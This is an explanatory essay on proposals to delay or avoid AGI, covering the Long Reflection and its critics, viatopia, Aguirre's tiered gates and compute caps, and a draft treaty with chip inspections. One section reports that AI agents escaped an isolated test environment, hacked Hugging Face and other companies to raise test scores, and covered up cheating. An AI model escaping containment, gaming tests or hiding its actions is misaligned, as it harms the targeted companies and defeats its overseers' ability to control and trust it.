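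Ord thinks progress in most areas would continue during the Long Reflection. He compares it to the Renaissance, when intellectual projects lasted for centuries while people got on with their lives. MacAskill once imagined 10 billion people debating the meaning of life, but MichaelA doubts that everyone should take part. MichaelA also notes that people could still do anything minor or anything they were very confident was good.

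In his 2022 book, MacAskill calls for experiments as well as debate. Different societies would try different ways of living, people could move fairly freely between them, and free speech would help better ideas spread. He also suggests that international rules might stop any one country from becoming populous enough to dominate the rest.

### What would end it

Ord's ultimate aim is a final answer about the best future, but he thinks people can move on without one if they are confident enough in the broad shape of the future they want before each irreversible step. The restrictions could therefore end one at a time, and a society might permit a well-understood change to human biology long before it permitted settling other galaxies.

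For the most dangerous choices, he suggests delays or a large supermajority, as many constitutions require for amendments. He would apply the same safeguards to a decision to give up humanity's commitment to its own survival, in the unlikely case that people later found good reasons to do so.

MacAskill hopes that very well-informed people with plenty of time would reach the same answer. If they didn't, he would be more inclined to suspect that no single answer exists. People could then compromise. One possibility he mentions is to give each of ten billion people an equal share of the universe, perhaps a thousand galaxies each, and let them trade.

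Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he wants a consensus that people would still accept in a thousand years, rather than a truce based on who holds power at the time. Arden Koehler, one of the interviewers, asked whether the Reflection would just look like politics. Ord conceded that current public debate falls far below his standard. He took some comfort that philosophers and other writers can discuss these questions calmly now, before anyone can act on the answers.

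This exit condition is more definite than Aguirre's, since officials can at least count votes. But Ord and MacAskill don't settle who would vote, or who would decide whether a proposed action is irreversible.

### Hanson's objections

Robin Hanson argued against the idea in October 2021, beginning with the amount of control it would require. People's small choices tend to move in the same direction, and within a few decades they add up to changes that are extremely hard to undo. Most of humanity now lives in cities, for example, because of billions of separate choices, not because any authority decided it. Preventing a nuclear war requires watching a few governments and weapons, but preventing all practically irreversible change for centuries would require supervising almost everything people do. Hanson thought an organisation able to do that would deserve the name "world government".

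Ord wants to avoid a world government because he fears it could make bad values permanent. He prefers the fewest binding international rules that would stop one or two countries from endangering everyone. MichaelA adds that a civilisation which had reached existential security would probably already know how to stop individuals from taking catastrophic actions. This is a fair answer about deliberate acts such as releasing a pathogen, but it doesn't address slow social change, which has no culprit and no particular moment at which anyone could intervene.

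Hanson's next objection was that waiting would change the people who wait. Anyone who grew up in a static world devoted to discussing values would get used to it, and many would come to think it the proper way to live. They would then judge proposals to end the Reflection by values they had learned from living in it.

His third objection is that if ending the period requires a strong consensus, a small group can prevent it. If the rule required 90% support, a little over 10% of the population could keep the restrictions in place, and after several centuries without much change it would be surprising if fewer people than that preferred to leave things alone. A lower threshold makes a minority veto less likely but makes it easier for a temporary majority to do something irreversible. Ord's approach of ending restrictions one at a time limits the damage from a veto, because a minority that blocked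 one step would not necessarily block the others.

Hanson (2022) returned to the subject in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, after MacAskill's book came out. MacAskill accepts that society would have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values, and calls this the "lock-in paradox". Without them, he argues, the cultures best at gaining military power would eventually eliminate the rest. Hanson replied that a central power strong enough to limit competition between cultures might itself cause the lock-in, and faster than competition would. He also doubted that deliberation by experts has ever done much to change people's values. If he is right about that, the Reflection would carry the risks of central power with little prospect of the moral progress meant to justify them.

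### Whether a protected society reasons worse

In September 2022 a forum writer known as Larks argued that the Reflection might make people worse at thinking. In the past, a tribe whose beliefs were too false could no longer hunt, an army that misunderstood the world lost wars, and a firm that misjudged its customers went bankrupt. Such tests punish bad reasoning and give status to people who reason well. A society with no wars, little growth and no new places to settle would lack most of these tests.

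Ideas would still compete in such a society, but they could win for the wrong reasons. A belief can spread because it is fun to hold, because it makes the believer look good, or because its followers shame everyone else. Larks thought universities show this danger, because an academic's career depends heavily on what other academics think of them, whereas a company that hires people for their opinions instead of their ability loses money. Without growth, people could also get richer only at one another's expense. They would put more effort into politics, where moral arguments help people win, and much of what passed for reflection would be propaganda for conclusions already chosen.

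One reply is that hunting, war and trade don't test moral beliefs. Slave-owning societies won many wars. MacAskill also says that faster growth or higher birth rates don't make a society morally better. Larks answered that practical work trains habits people can use in moral philosophy, such as following a chain of logic and staying open to new arguments. That is plausible, but it supports keeping engineers and businesses much more than it supports keeping war.

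MacAskill's own test of a society is migration, since people moving there is some evidence that it is better than the one they left. Larks found two faults in this test. First, a society can be pleasant because it depends on others, as when its members have no children and it relies on immigrants from societies where people do. Second, if international rules capped the population of powerful countries, the most attractive ones might have to close their borders, which would end the test where it was most informative.

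Larks recognised that MacAskill doesn't clearly forbid economic growth, but criticised a harsh version because future generations might adopt it. The criticism is much weaker against Ord's version, in which most progress continues. It still applies in part, because a civilisation forbidden to leave its home star will eventually run short of resources. Larks concluded that moral reflection should happen alongside growth and space settlement, not before them.

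A commenter on Larks's post pointed out that many people form their deepest commitments in response to an urgent wrong, such as poverty or cruelty. The Reflection is supposed to begin after people have dealt with the worst of these wrongs, so participants might never develop such commitments. The commenter didn't say whether this would make their judgement better or worse.

### Choices made on the way to safety

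Stocker doubts that the first two stages can happen in the right order. He argues that removing the risk of nuclear war would probably require a global government or one power with a monopoly on nuclear weapons. Establishing either would be a momentous choice of the kind the Reflection is meant to examine, and it might be irreversible. The same could be true of the political changes needed to prevent engineered pandemics or dangerous AI.

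Enhancement raises the same difficulty. MacAskill would welcome more intelligent and empathetic people, because these traits seem good on nearly any moral view, and he thinks such people would be more likely to find the right answers. But whether humans should alter themselves is one of the main questions they would have to answer. Stocker also suggests that people might tolerate the wait only if they lived long enough to see its end, which would require another decision about human nature in advance.

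Stocker then considers someone who wants to be the first to explore the galaxy. The more likely it seems that somebody will break the pause, the less anyone gains by keeping to it, so suspicion alone could make it collapse. Stocker concludes that everyone would put the chance of completing the Reflection at zero. This goes too far, because the pause collapses only if some group can break it and expects to gain by going first. However, he expects that ruling this out would require authoritarian institutions, which would bring back the problems of a singleton.

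Lukas Gloor, a writer on ethics whom MichaelA quotes, argued in 2018 that if careful and compassionate people end up in charge of the future, they will already have avoided most of the worst outcomes. He thinks most future suffering is likely to come from cases where events pass a point of no return before such people have any control. The Reflection would not help in those cases, so anyone who mainly wants to prevent suffering can't leave the problem to later generations.

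Stocker also questions whether there is an answer to find. MacAskill hopes for a goal that many systems of value can share. Stocker, following the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, replies that some good things exclude one another. Athens offered its citizens broad political participation, Sparta offered discipline and military service, and no city could fully have both. More time to think doesn't remove such a conflict. He adds that if Aristotle defended slavery because his society depended on it, philosophers in the Reflection might defend whatever their society depended on.

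The best counter-argument Stocker can find is that computers might make the Reflection very short. On the estimates he cites, all human thought so far amounts to about 10^36 operations, and a planet-sized computer could perform 10^42 per second, enough to repeat all of that thought a million times a second. He answers that people could still make irreversible mistakes while building the machine, and that the result would no longer be a long reflection. A world that had banned AGI could not use this shortcut and would have to rely on human minds and lifetimes.

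### Replies to Hanson, and narrower versions

Some defenders of the Reflection say that Hanson has different aims. They argue that the Reflection is meant to make the future good by human standards, so someone who doesn't share that purpose would see only its drawbacks. One commenter argued that the future economy of competing uploads Hanson describes in *The Age of Em* would contain very little of what people value today. Hanson disputed this, saying that the world of uploads contains a great deal that he values, probably more than the present world does. He confirmed that he would prefer even an unconstrained world of uploads to a Reflection that never ended.

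The charge may explain why Hanson minds a static world more than his critics do. It doesn't refute his claims about how much control the plan would require or how a minority could keep it from ending, because those are predictions that someone with conventional values could accept.

Another commenter granted that a permanent Reflection was a danger but thought it better than extinction or a ruthless economy of uploads. They also observed that most of human history was nearly static, so people could probably adapt to a world that changed little. Such adaptability would make the Reflection easier to sustain, but it also supports Hanson's fear that people would never want it to end.

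A stronger reply, from one defender, is to forbid only changes that nobody could reverse even in principle, and to permit those that are just very hard to reverse. Most social change could then go on without supervision, which removes much of Hanson's first objection. Hanson replied that reversibility depends on how much difficulty we accept, and that if we accept any amount, it isn't clear that anything short of total extinction is irreversible. But there are other clear candidates, such as launching a fleet of self-copying probes at close to the speed of light, which nobody could realistically call back.

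Self-interest also affects which restraints would last. If scientists learned how to stop ageing, a ban on life extension would meet resistance from nearly everyone who was growing old. As one commenter pointed out, a government could hardly fund research on Alzheimer's disease while forbidding, for the next few millennia, anything that extended life beyond 120 years. A ban on settling other galaxies might hold with modest enforcement, because the voyage would be very expensive and nobody who paid for it would live to see the arrival. AGI is closer to life extension, because its developers expect large profits soon.

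The shortest version commenters suggested is a decades-long moratorium on the most transformative AI, lasting until governments agreed on what to do next. Medicine and the fight against poverty would still advance, but more slowly. The commenter who raised the idea considered it unthinkable at the time unless a disaster first convinced the American and Chinese governments. The moratorium avoids most of Hanson's objections because it restricts one technology for about one lifetime. But it would leave little time for the moral progress MacAskill hopes for. In the case of slavery, that progress took more than two thousand years after Aristotle.

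### Viatopia

MacAskill has since adopted a broader aim, which he calls viatopia. In *Viatopia* (2026), an essay for Forethought, the research organisation where he works, he describes it as a temporary condition from which society is likely to reach a near-best future, even if nobody yet knows what that future would be like. He compares it to high ground that lost travellers climb to see where to go.

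He contrasts it with two other approaches. Utopians choose an ideal society and aim straight for it, and later generations have usually found those ideals appalling. "Protopians" fix the most urgent problem, then the next one. MacAskill thinks this isn't enough when superintelligence could bring many huge problems at once, because people would need some way to decide which matter most. He would instead build up things that are useful whichever future people choose, such as wealth, scientific knowledge, low catastrophic risk, the ability to avoid war, and institutions in which better arguments tend to win.

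The footnoted version of the essay, Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, gives a precise threshold. A society is a viatopia if its expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome, meaning one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. If such an outcome is worth 100 and an empty future is worth 0, a society with a 60% chance of the first and a 40% chance of the second has an expected value of 60, so it qualifies. If half of that 40% were instead a future terrible enough to be worth −100, the expected value would fall to 40 and the society would not qualify. Nobody can measure these quantities, so the definition is mainly useful for showing that a good chance of success isn't enough if failure would be horrific.

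The Long Reflection is one possible viatopia, but a viatopia doesn't have to pause anything or last long. MacAskill now thinks superintelligent help could shorten the reflection so much that it would be unwise to assume it would take long in calendar time. He mentions other candidates, including the philosopher Robert Nozick's "meta-utopia", in which many communities pursue their own ideals, anyone may leave, and none may impose its ideal on the others. A meta-utopia would preserve more of the practical tests Larks wanted, although somebody would still have to protect the right to leave.

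MacAskill hasn't settled who should hold power in a viatopia. In *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (Wiblin, 2026), he favoured spreading it widely, because any single ruler probably has mistaken values and hears too little disagreement to correct them. He compared the task to the American Constitutional Convention, which locked in a way of making decisions without fixing their outcomes. When to make the major decisions is also an open question.

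Readers of Forethought's newsletter raised some of the same doubts about viatopia that people had about the Reflection. One objected that there is no "we" able to hold such a discussion, since people can't agree on much smaller matters. Another asked whether society should stay in viatopia forever and treat every answer as provisional. Hanson feared an endless Reflection because he expected it to be static, but an endless viatopia could keep changing as long as it avoided steps that closed off better futures.

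MacAskill wrote about viatopia as a guide for the transition to superintelligence, not as a reason to prevent it. A society without AGI might still count as a viatopia if it was safe and could change course. H.F.'s permanent human world almost certainly would not, because the ban would remove most of the alternatives before people had finished comparing them. The exception would be if the best feasible future is a world of unenhanced people on Earth.

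## Progress with AI tools but without AGI

MacAskill plans for the arrival of superintelligence, but Aguirre would rather the world build neither superintelligence nor AGI for now, while still building a great deal of other AI. His future is very different from H.F.'s plateau, because scientists would keep inventing, medicine would keep improving and people might live much longer. He calls his limits gates, which people would close to machines able to replace them.

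### Where the gates would stand

A self-driving car acts on its own, GPT-4 can discuss almost any subject, and AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, works at expert level. Aguirre counts the car as strong in autonomy, GPT-4 in generality and AlphaFold in intelligence. He thinks the most acute dangers arise when one system is strong in all three, a combination that only humans have had so far. In an appendix he defines "strong" as follows:

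- **Autonomy:** the system can carry out tasks with many steps, or complex actions in the real world, without significant human oversight, or someone could easily make it do so.
- **Generality:** it works across a wide range of tasks, including some that nobody trained it for, and can learn new ones.
- **Intelligence:** it matches human experts at the tasks it does best. A general system has to do this across a broad range.

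The rules get stricter as these properties combine. Most of them require a safety case, a documented argument that the risk of major harm is below a stated level.

| Tier | System | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three | No requirements | No requirements |
| 1 | Strong in one | No requirements | Depends on risk and use; possibly a safety case |
| 2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | Approved safety case and independent audits |
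| 3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Guaranteed limit on the risk of major harm, and an off-switch that nobody can remove |
| 4 | Above either cap on computation | Illegal | Illegal |

Under Aguirre's plan, a developer could in principle get a licence for a tier 3 system, although he calls the plan a prohibition on full AGI. It bans outright only systems above the caps, and he intends those caps as a barrier to superintelligence.

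### Caps and liability

The caps would limit each system to 10^27 operations (single additions or multiplications) in total and 10^20 per second. By the estimate Aguirre cites, training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, so the cap on the total is about 50 times higher. As of March 2025, no trained system had reached it. The total includes the work of any larger model that produced training data, so a company couldn't stay under the cap by training a small model on a big one's answers.

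The speed cap would affect some systems much more than others. Aguirre estimates that a model like GPT-4 needs 10^15 to 10^16 operations per second to handle text as fast as a person. OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers, probably needed about 10^20 to match human speed on a set of abstract puzzles. Under the cap, a model like GPT-4 could work at least 10,000 times faster than a person, but a model like o3 could only match human speed.

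Aguirre would build enforcement into the chips. A chip could stop after a set number of operations until a regulator renewed its licence, and it could connect only to other chips on an approved list. (How countries would check on one another is a matter for a treaty.)

Better algorithms would weaken the caps. In image recognition, the computation needed for a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the most capable AI followed the same trend, the requirement would fall almost a hundredfold in five years, and the cap would have to drop from 10^27 to about 10^25 to have the same effect. Aguirre currently proposes 10^25 only as the level at which companies would have to report what they are doing. He accepts that a cap would not be useful for very long if this trend held. He also thinks it would have to be quite low to prevent AGI capable of serious damage.

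Because regulation is slow, he wants legislators to change the liability rules straight away. The European Union's AI Act took about three and a half years to come into force after it was proposed. Developers of systems strong in all three properties would face strict liability, meaning they would pay for harm even if they had been careful. Liability would also be joint and several, so a victim could pursue any company involved for the whole amount. Executives could face personal liability for gross negligence, and criminal charges in the worst cases. Developers who showed that their system was weak, narrow, passive, reliably controllable, or at least ten times below the caps could return to ordinary liability, under which a victim has to prove fault.

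These rules would discourage a company from taking risks it might have to pay for. They would be a weaker deterrent if the damage from a catastrophe could exceed the company's assets, and no deterrent if the catastrophe would leave nobody able to sue. Aguirre agrees that liability can't replace regulation of the largest risks.

### Example: searching for an antibiotic

Suppose a laboratory wants a new antibiotic. It could use several kinds of AI:

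- A program predicts which molecules will stick to a bacterial protein. It is expert but narrow, and takes no action itself, so it belongs in tier 1. AlphaFold used about a hundred-thousandth as much computation as GPT-4, so the caps would hardly matter to a program like this.
- A general assistant reads the research, suggests compounds and waits for a chemist to reply. It is general and expert, which puts it in tier 2.
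- A robotic laboratory makes and tests compounds overnight. It is autonomous, and expert at a narrow job, so it also belongs in tier 2.
- An agent receives the instruction to find an antibiotic. For months it reads papers, designs compounds, runs the robots, orders supplies and revises its plan. It is strong in all three properties and needs a tier 3 licence.

The same agent would be illegal if its training had taken more than 10^27 operations. Aguirre would also move some narrow systems, such as an expert program for virology, up a tier because of their subject.

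A laboratory that connects the tier 2 assistant to the tier 2 robots is the difficult case. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of Keep the Future Human on what to build instead of AGI, Aguirre encourages combinations like this, provided that people can follow what the parts are doing and make the key decisions themselves. The combination is a tool if a chemist studies each batch of compounds before approving it, but it becomes an agent if the chemist gets used to clicking "approve" without reading, even though the software hasn't changed. An inspector would therefore have to watch how people worked as well as examine the program.

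Aguirre thinks a world limited to AI tools without AGI would lose "surprisingly little". He admits that cures would take longer and calls this a real drawback. The delay might be modest for antibiotics, because clinical trials take years whoever designs the drug. He also quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought that models no larger than GPT-4 could support 20 or 30 years of very strong economic growth.

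Aguirre thinks this world would need further reforms to be comfortable. AI tools could still displace many workers, help criminals impersonate people, and produce entertainment designed to addict a particular viewer. He suggests a basic income, limits on releasing powerful models for anyone to modify, and AI assistants with a legal duty to put their users' interests first. He says these dangers are "probably manageable" as long as the tools remain close to as powerful as the best systems of early 2025.

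### How tools became agents

When Aguirre wrote, most general systems could not carry out long plans accurately. He pointed out that to have a 50% chance of completing a 20-step task, a system has to get each step right about 97% of the time, and for a 200-step task about 99.7% of the time. A tool can therefore become an agent just by making fewer mistakes, even if nobody intends it to. METR has found that the length of tasks AI systems can complete has grown steeply since GPT-4, which fits this pattern.

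Developers now rely on such systems for their own work. Telling the Future's *Is This the Singularity?* cites Anthropic's report that its models wrote 80% of the company's new code in May 2026. It also describes how hundreds of AI agents escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, to get better test scores. According to Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*, OpenAI disclosed that several other companies had been hacked too.

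People disagree about what to call this behaviour. Tegmark told Democracy Now! that AI systems now have goals of their own that they can pursue in the world. The Breakthrough Journal essay *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, by two writers sceptical of predictions of AI catastrophe, accepts that the agents violated instructions, broke into outside databases and covered up cheating, but finds little evidence that they acted of their own volition.

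Aguirre's definition avoids this dispute because it depends on what a system can do without oversight, whatever its motives. By that standard, the agents that attacked Hugging Face had strong autonomy. They ran on general models, and Aguirre had already given o3 as an example of strong intelligence, so the leading agents of 2026 very probably belong in tier 3. Under his rules, their developers would have needed approval before training them and, before releasing them, would have had to guarantee a limit on the harm they could do. The attack suggests that OpenAI could not have given such a guarantee.

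As a result, the proposal has become harder to carry out. In early 2025, closing the gates mostly meant not building certain systems, but by October 2026 it would also mean withdrawing or restricting products that people use every day. Aguirre had warned that reversing course is exceedingly difficult once a system is in wide use.

Companies could not comply by selling the same models as chatbots, because a system counts as autonomous if someone could easily make it so. Aguirre notes that software wrapped around a language model can turn it into an agent. He suggests training models with little ability to plan, or building "oracles" that avoid questions about what to do. Either would make the assistant less useful to the chemist, who mostly wants to know which experiment to run next. A regulator would probably have to regulate degrees of autonomy, for example by limiting how long a system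 may work before a person reviews it and specifying which actions always need a signature.

### When the gates could open

Aguirre's general condition for ending the restrictions is a deliberate decision by humanity as a whole. For the caps, he proposes that an international agency set them by agreement among its members. The agency could lower them as algorithms improved, or raise them if doing so was safe, "at say the level of provable safety guarantees".

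Aguirre defines a guarantee as a stated probability of failure together with a reason to believe it. The best reason would be a mathematical proof that the system has some property, such as always letting a person shut it down. Engineers can prove simple properties of short programs. Aguirre hopes AI will help them do the same for much larger programs, including AI systems, but admits that this is very ambitious.

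The condition might never be met for superintelligence, which Aguirre considers inherently uncontrollable. He doubts that developers can solve the problem by having each generation of AI make the next one safe. That would be like a fern charming a six-year-old into looking after it, and the child writing instructions for a seven-year-old, who writes instructions for an eight-year-old, and so on up to the chief executive of General Motors. The company still would not end up working for the fern. Aguirre has some hope for a superintelligence built by completely different methods. He also allows that people might one day choose to let machines run the world, if they were convinced that the machines would do it better and treat them well. People would then be relying on the machines' good intentions instead of on proof that humans could control them.

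Lifting the restrictions could be dangerous in itself. In a 2023 review of a debate about pausing AI, Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten explained that a pause on training large models does little to slow the improvement of computer chips. When the pause ends, companies can use several years of hardware improvements at once, so AI advances in one jump instead of in small steps that researchers can study. Aguirre's agency could avoid this by raising the caps gradually, if its members resisted pressure to raise them all at once.

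Aguirre argues that waiting is safer than rushing because almost everyone will still receive the benefits of AGI if it comes later. That is true if the wait is short, but over several decades many people alive today would die before AGI arrived. How much their deaths should count depends partly on whether one holds a person-affecting view.

### Hopes for a world without AGI

Aguirre concentrates on AI, but much of what people want from the future has little to do with it. *Concrete positive visions for a future without AGI*, an essay posted on LessWrong in 2023, lists technologies and reforms that could make the world much better without AGI, "at least for a while". It responds to people who expect civilisation to stagnate or collapse without AGI. It argues that people should have something specific to work towards, without claiming that success is likely.

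| Hope | Examples | Need for advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Plentiful solar and nuclear power | None |
| Institutions | Prediction markets, land value taxes, new cities with their own rules, fewer occupational licences | None |
| Automation | Self-driving lorries, robots for cleaning and factory work | Existing AI, with better robotics |
| Genetic engineering | Altered genes that spread through wild mosquitoes and stop malaria | None for the mosquitoes, though AI tools would help with complex traits |
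| Medicine | Much longer lives | Unclear |
| Cryonics | Preserving people at very low temperatures after death, in the hope of reviving them | None for preservation, perhaps a great deal for revival |

The first two rows depend mainly on politics. The essay argues that regulation now holds back nuclear power more than technology does. It also describes a possible system for approving new drugs through a prediction market. People would bet on whether a drug will meet set standards of safety and effectiveness, and private insurers would cover the liability. The bettors would still need trial results, and a company with billions at stake would have a reason to manipulate the price.

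Longer lives are harder to achieve because the experiments are slow. One commenter pointed out that nobody can be sure a treatment extends life until the people who took it have grown old. Researchers can measure signs of ageing in the blood instead, but a treatment might improve those signs without adding years. The commenter thought AI could help by predicting a drug's effects in advance. This might not require AGI. According to another remark in the discussion, a distant successor to AlphaFold would probably help a lot. Such a program would be legal under Aguirre's rules.

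Cryonics depends most on the restrictions ending. The essay's author guesses that reviving a well-preserved brain is about as hard as extending life indefinitely, and that both would be trivial for a superintelligence. Supporters of cryonics usually expect patients to be revived by molecular machines that repair the brain or by a scan that turns it into an upload. A ban on all three technologies would rule out both methods, so patients would have to stay frozen until the ban was lifted.

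The author thinks a world that had solved even a few of these problems would be better prepared to build AGI safely later, and doesn't present any of this as a permanent substitute for AGI.

### Alexander's "short and grim" forecast

Alexander was much more pessimistic. He wrote that he expects the future to be "short and grim" if humanity never gets AI. He thought people would most likely kill themselves with engineered pathogens. Otherwise, he expected the world to be impoverished and its institutions damaged by economic stagnation, rising authoritarianism, falling birth rates and what he sees as genetic decline. He saw a more than 50% chance that within 100 years people would "end up dead or careening towards Venezuela", compared with about a 20% chance that AI would destroy the world.

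He expected most of these dangers to take a few generations to reach a crisis, so he didn't conclude that companies should hurry. He thought short, well-designed pauses could make AI much safer without adding much risk of collapse. But he warned against permanently banning both AI and genetic enhancement, the only other technology he thought could change the outcome.

The 20% refers to the destruction of the world, while the 50% also includes becoming a poor and badly governed country, from which people can recover. Alexander gave no separate figures for pathogens, births or institutions, so a reader can't tell how much of the 50% is extinction.

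Alexander's critics reply that these problems are real, but that none creates anything close to a 50% chance of death or dystopia within a century, or justifies accepting a 20% risk from AI. Ord, for instance, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics this century at about 1 in 30, roughly a sixth of Alexander's 20% for AI. Politics has gone badly in many countries over the past decade but has improved greatly over the past century, and a forecast should consider both.

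This reply works only if AI is as dangerous as Alexander thinks, and some experts believe it isn't. In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, Mounk interviewed Kaplan, a computer scientist who regards biological warfare and possibly nuclear war as real existential risks but considers extinction by AI about as likely as an alien landing. If Kaplan is right, a ban on AGI would protect people from very little, and even a modest increase in the danger from pathogens would outweigh that protection.

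Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* adds that AI systems able to design a deadly virus might also design a vaccine against it, or even one vaccine against all such threats. This is a good argument against banning all AI, but a weaker one against Aguirre's position, since he would allow expert programs for designing vaccines but regulate them closely because they could be misused. An AGI might design a vaccine sooner, but it could also make an attack with such a virus easier.

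AI tools could speed up or slow the decay of institutions. Aguirre thinks AI has so far made public debate worse by flooding it with generated material and promoting divisive content. He hopes better-designed systems will trace where claims come from, mediate disputes and summarise the views of a whole city. He doesn't expect markets or companies to produce such systems on their own.

### Falling population and the supply of ideas

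Alexander's concern about birth rates has more support now than when he wrote. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) put the chance that world population will peak this century at 80%, up from about 30% a decade earlier. IISD's *Global Population to Peak This Century* reports a projected peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then a slight fall to 10.2 billion by 2100, which would still be about two billion more people than in 2025.

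Newer estimates are lower. *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (Aris, 2026) reports on a paper by the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, who expect the population to peak in 2056. Wood Mackenzie, an energy consultancy, also thinks the United Nations' figure for 2060 may be too high. Even with a peak in 2056, the population would keep growing for another thirty years.

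A smaller population would produce fewer new ideas. Suppose each person contributes the same number per year on average. If the population shrank by 1% every year forever, humanity would produce only as many more ideas as the starting population would in 100 years, whereas a constant population would keep producing them indefinitely. The difference is much smaller for a temporary ban. After 50 years of the same decline, people would have produced about 79% as many ideas as a constant population would have.

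This calculation is probably too pessimistic, since only a small fraction of people do research. Countries could train a larger share of their populations as researchers, and many talented people in poor countries have never had that opportunity. AI tools could also make each researcher more productive.

It is uncertain how much AI tools can compensate for the lack of AGI. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes the economist Charles Jones as observing that a desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s. Yet the American economy kept growing at about 2% a year. One explanation is that products requiring many steps have weak links, and the slowest steps limit the whole process. If AI instantly completed half the work on a drug that takes ten years to develop, the other half would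 still take five years.

Under Aguirre's rules, many of the slow steps would be those that people must do or approve, and a shrinking population would have fewer people to do them. AGI combined with capable robots might remove that limit, and this is the main economic benefit that a permanent ban would give up. A ban of ten or twenty years would probably give up much less, because weak links would also slow the effects of AGI.

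## A treaty against superintelligence and how it would end

Aguirre's caps on computation would work only if countries could check on one another, and he leaves that problem to a treaty. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has long warned about advanced AI, published a detailed draft of one in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes to stop the development of more capable general AI until people can build superintelligence safely, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades. People could keep using existing AI.

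The draft defines superintelligence as any AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. The halt would start much earlier, before anyone built an AGI that could automate AI research, because such a system might lead to superintelligence within months. Scher and colleagues note that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%, and that governments regulate nuclear power strictly for risks hundreds of times less likely. Anyone who thinks the risk is tiny, as Kaplan does, will find the treaty disproportionate.

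### Who would run it

The United States and China would lead the coalition because they have most of the leading developers. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did nothing about the rest of the world, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years.

The two governments would form an Executive Council, which could admit other members later and would act only by unanimous agreement. A technical body would run the inspections and propose changes to the limits, and any Council member could veto its decisions. In an emergency, the technical body's director could change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

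Other countries could join the coalition and recommend amendments but not vote on them. The main benefit of joining would be access to AI chips, which the coalition would deny to outsiders. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but its disputed status makes it awkward to include. Under the draft, Taiwan would not sign but would declare itself bound, as it already does for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

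### The limits on training

The limits depend on the number of operations used to train a system.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | The developer hands over its code and data for review, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site both approve in writing |
| Above 10^24 | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
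| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, above 10^23 | Banned |

Runs that need approval could use only techniques on an approved list, so inspectors would notice if a developer had found a new method.

The ban starts at a thousandth of Aguirre's cap, or about a twentieth of the computation used to train GPT-4. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already passed it. Scher and colleagues set it low because nobody can predict what a system will be able to do before training it, and because better algorithms will make a training run of any given size more dangerous. They would prefer to regulate abilities directly, but computation is easier to measure.

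The draft treaty restricts training much more tightly than use. This made sense in August 2025, when it wasn't obvious to Scher and colleagues that existing systems could do much to advance the creation of superintelligence. They warned that if developers trained a system that could automate much of AI research, governments would also have to control its use, which would take more invasive measures. A year later Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research, by the company's own estimate, so a treaty signed in late 2026 would probably need rules on use that the draft doesn't contain.

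### Finding and watching the chips

Training limits only work if countries can't train in secret, so much of the draft concerns chips. It measures computing power in H100s, which are Nvidia chips designed for AI. Anyone whose chips have more computing power than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a declared and monitored building. Each country would find these clusters and register them within 120 days, update the register every 90 days, and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Owners would still own their chips and could use them remotely, as cloud computing customers already do.

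The figure of 16 fits the training limits. Running continuously, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations, so a small laboratory could do permitted work without supervision. It would need about two years to reach 10^24 operations and break the ban.

Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate any data centre with 10,000 or more H100 chips from its size and power consumption. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be hard to find, so governments would have to rely on sales records, police work and informants. New chips are easier to track because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print them.

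Inspectors would then check what the registered chips were doing. They could install cameras, measure power use, and rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether the results matched. They could also limit the speed of the cables between chips. With 2025 methods, training requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does, so slow cables would prevent training but still allow finished models to run. If inspectors couldn't verify a site, its chips would stay switched off. Chips with built-in monitoring might eventually replace inspectors, but Scher and colleagues expect secure versions to take another two to five years to develop.

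A country that suspected a hidden site could request a "challenge inspection". Inspectors would get access within 24 hours, and no country could receive more than 20 of these inspections a year. But the Council would have to approve each one unanimously, so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. A refusal would look suspicious, and the two countries would keep spying on each other, but the veto is still a serious gap because they are the countries most able to cheat.

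### Restricting research

The draft also bans or controls research that would make general AI systems much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as research on better AI chips and on methods of training across many scattered computers. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, would remain legal. The technical body could extend the restrictions to other routes to superintelligence, including AI modelled on the brain. This would cover some of the work on uploading that a ban on AI alone would miss.

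Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but think the treaty would fail without such restrictions. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued, work that takes 10^24 operations today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and anyone with 16 chips could do it in a week without telling anybody. Like Aguirre, they would lower the treaty's limits if necessary, but they also want to slow the gains in efficiency so that governments never have to inspect home computers.

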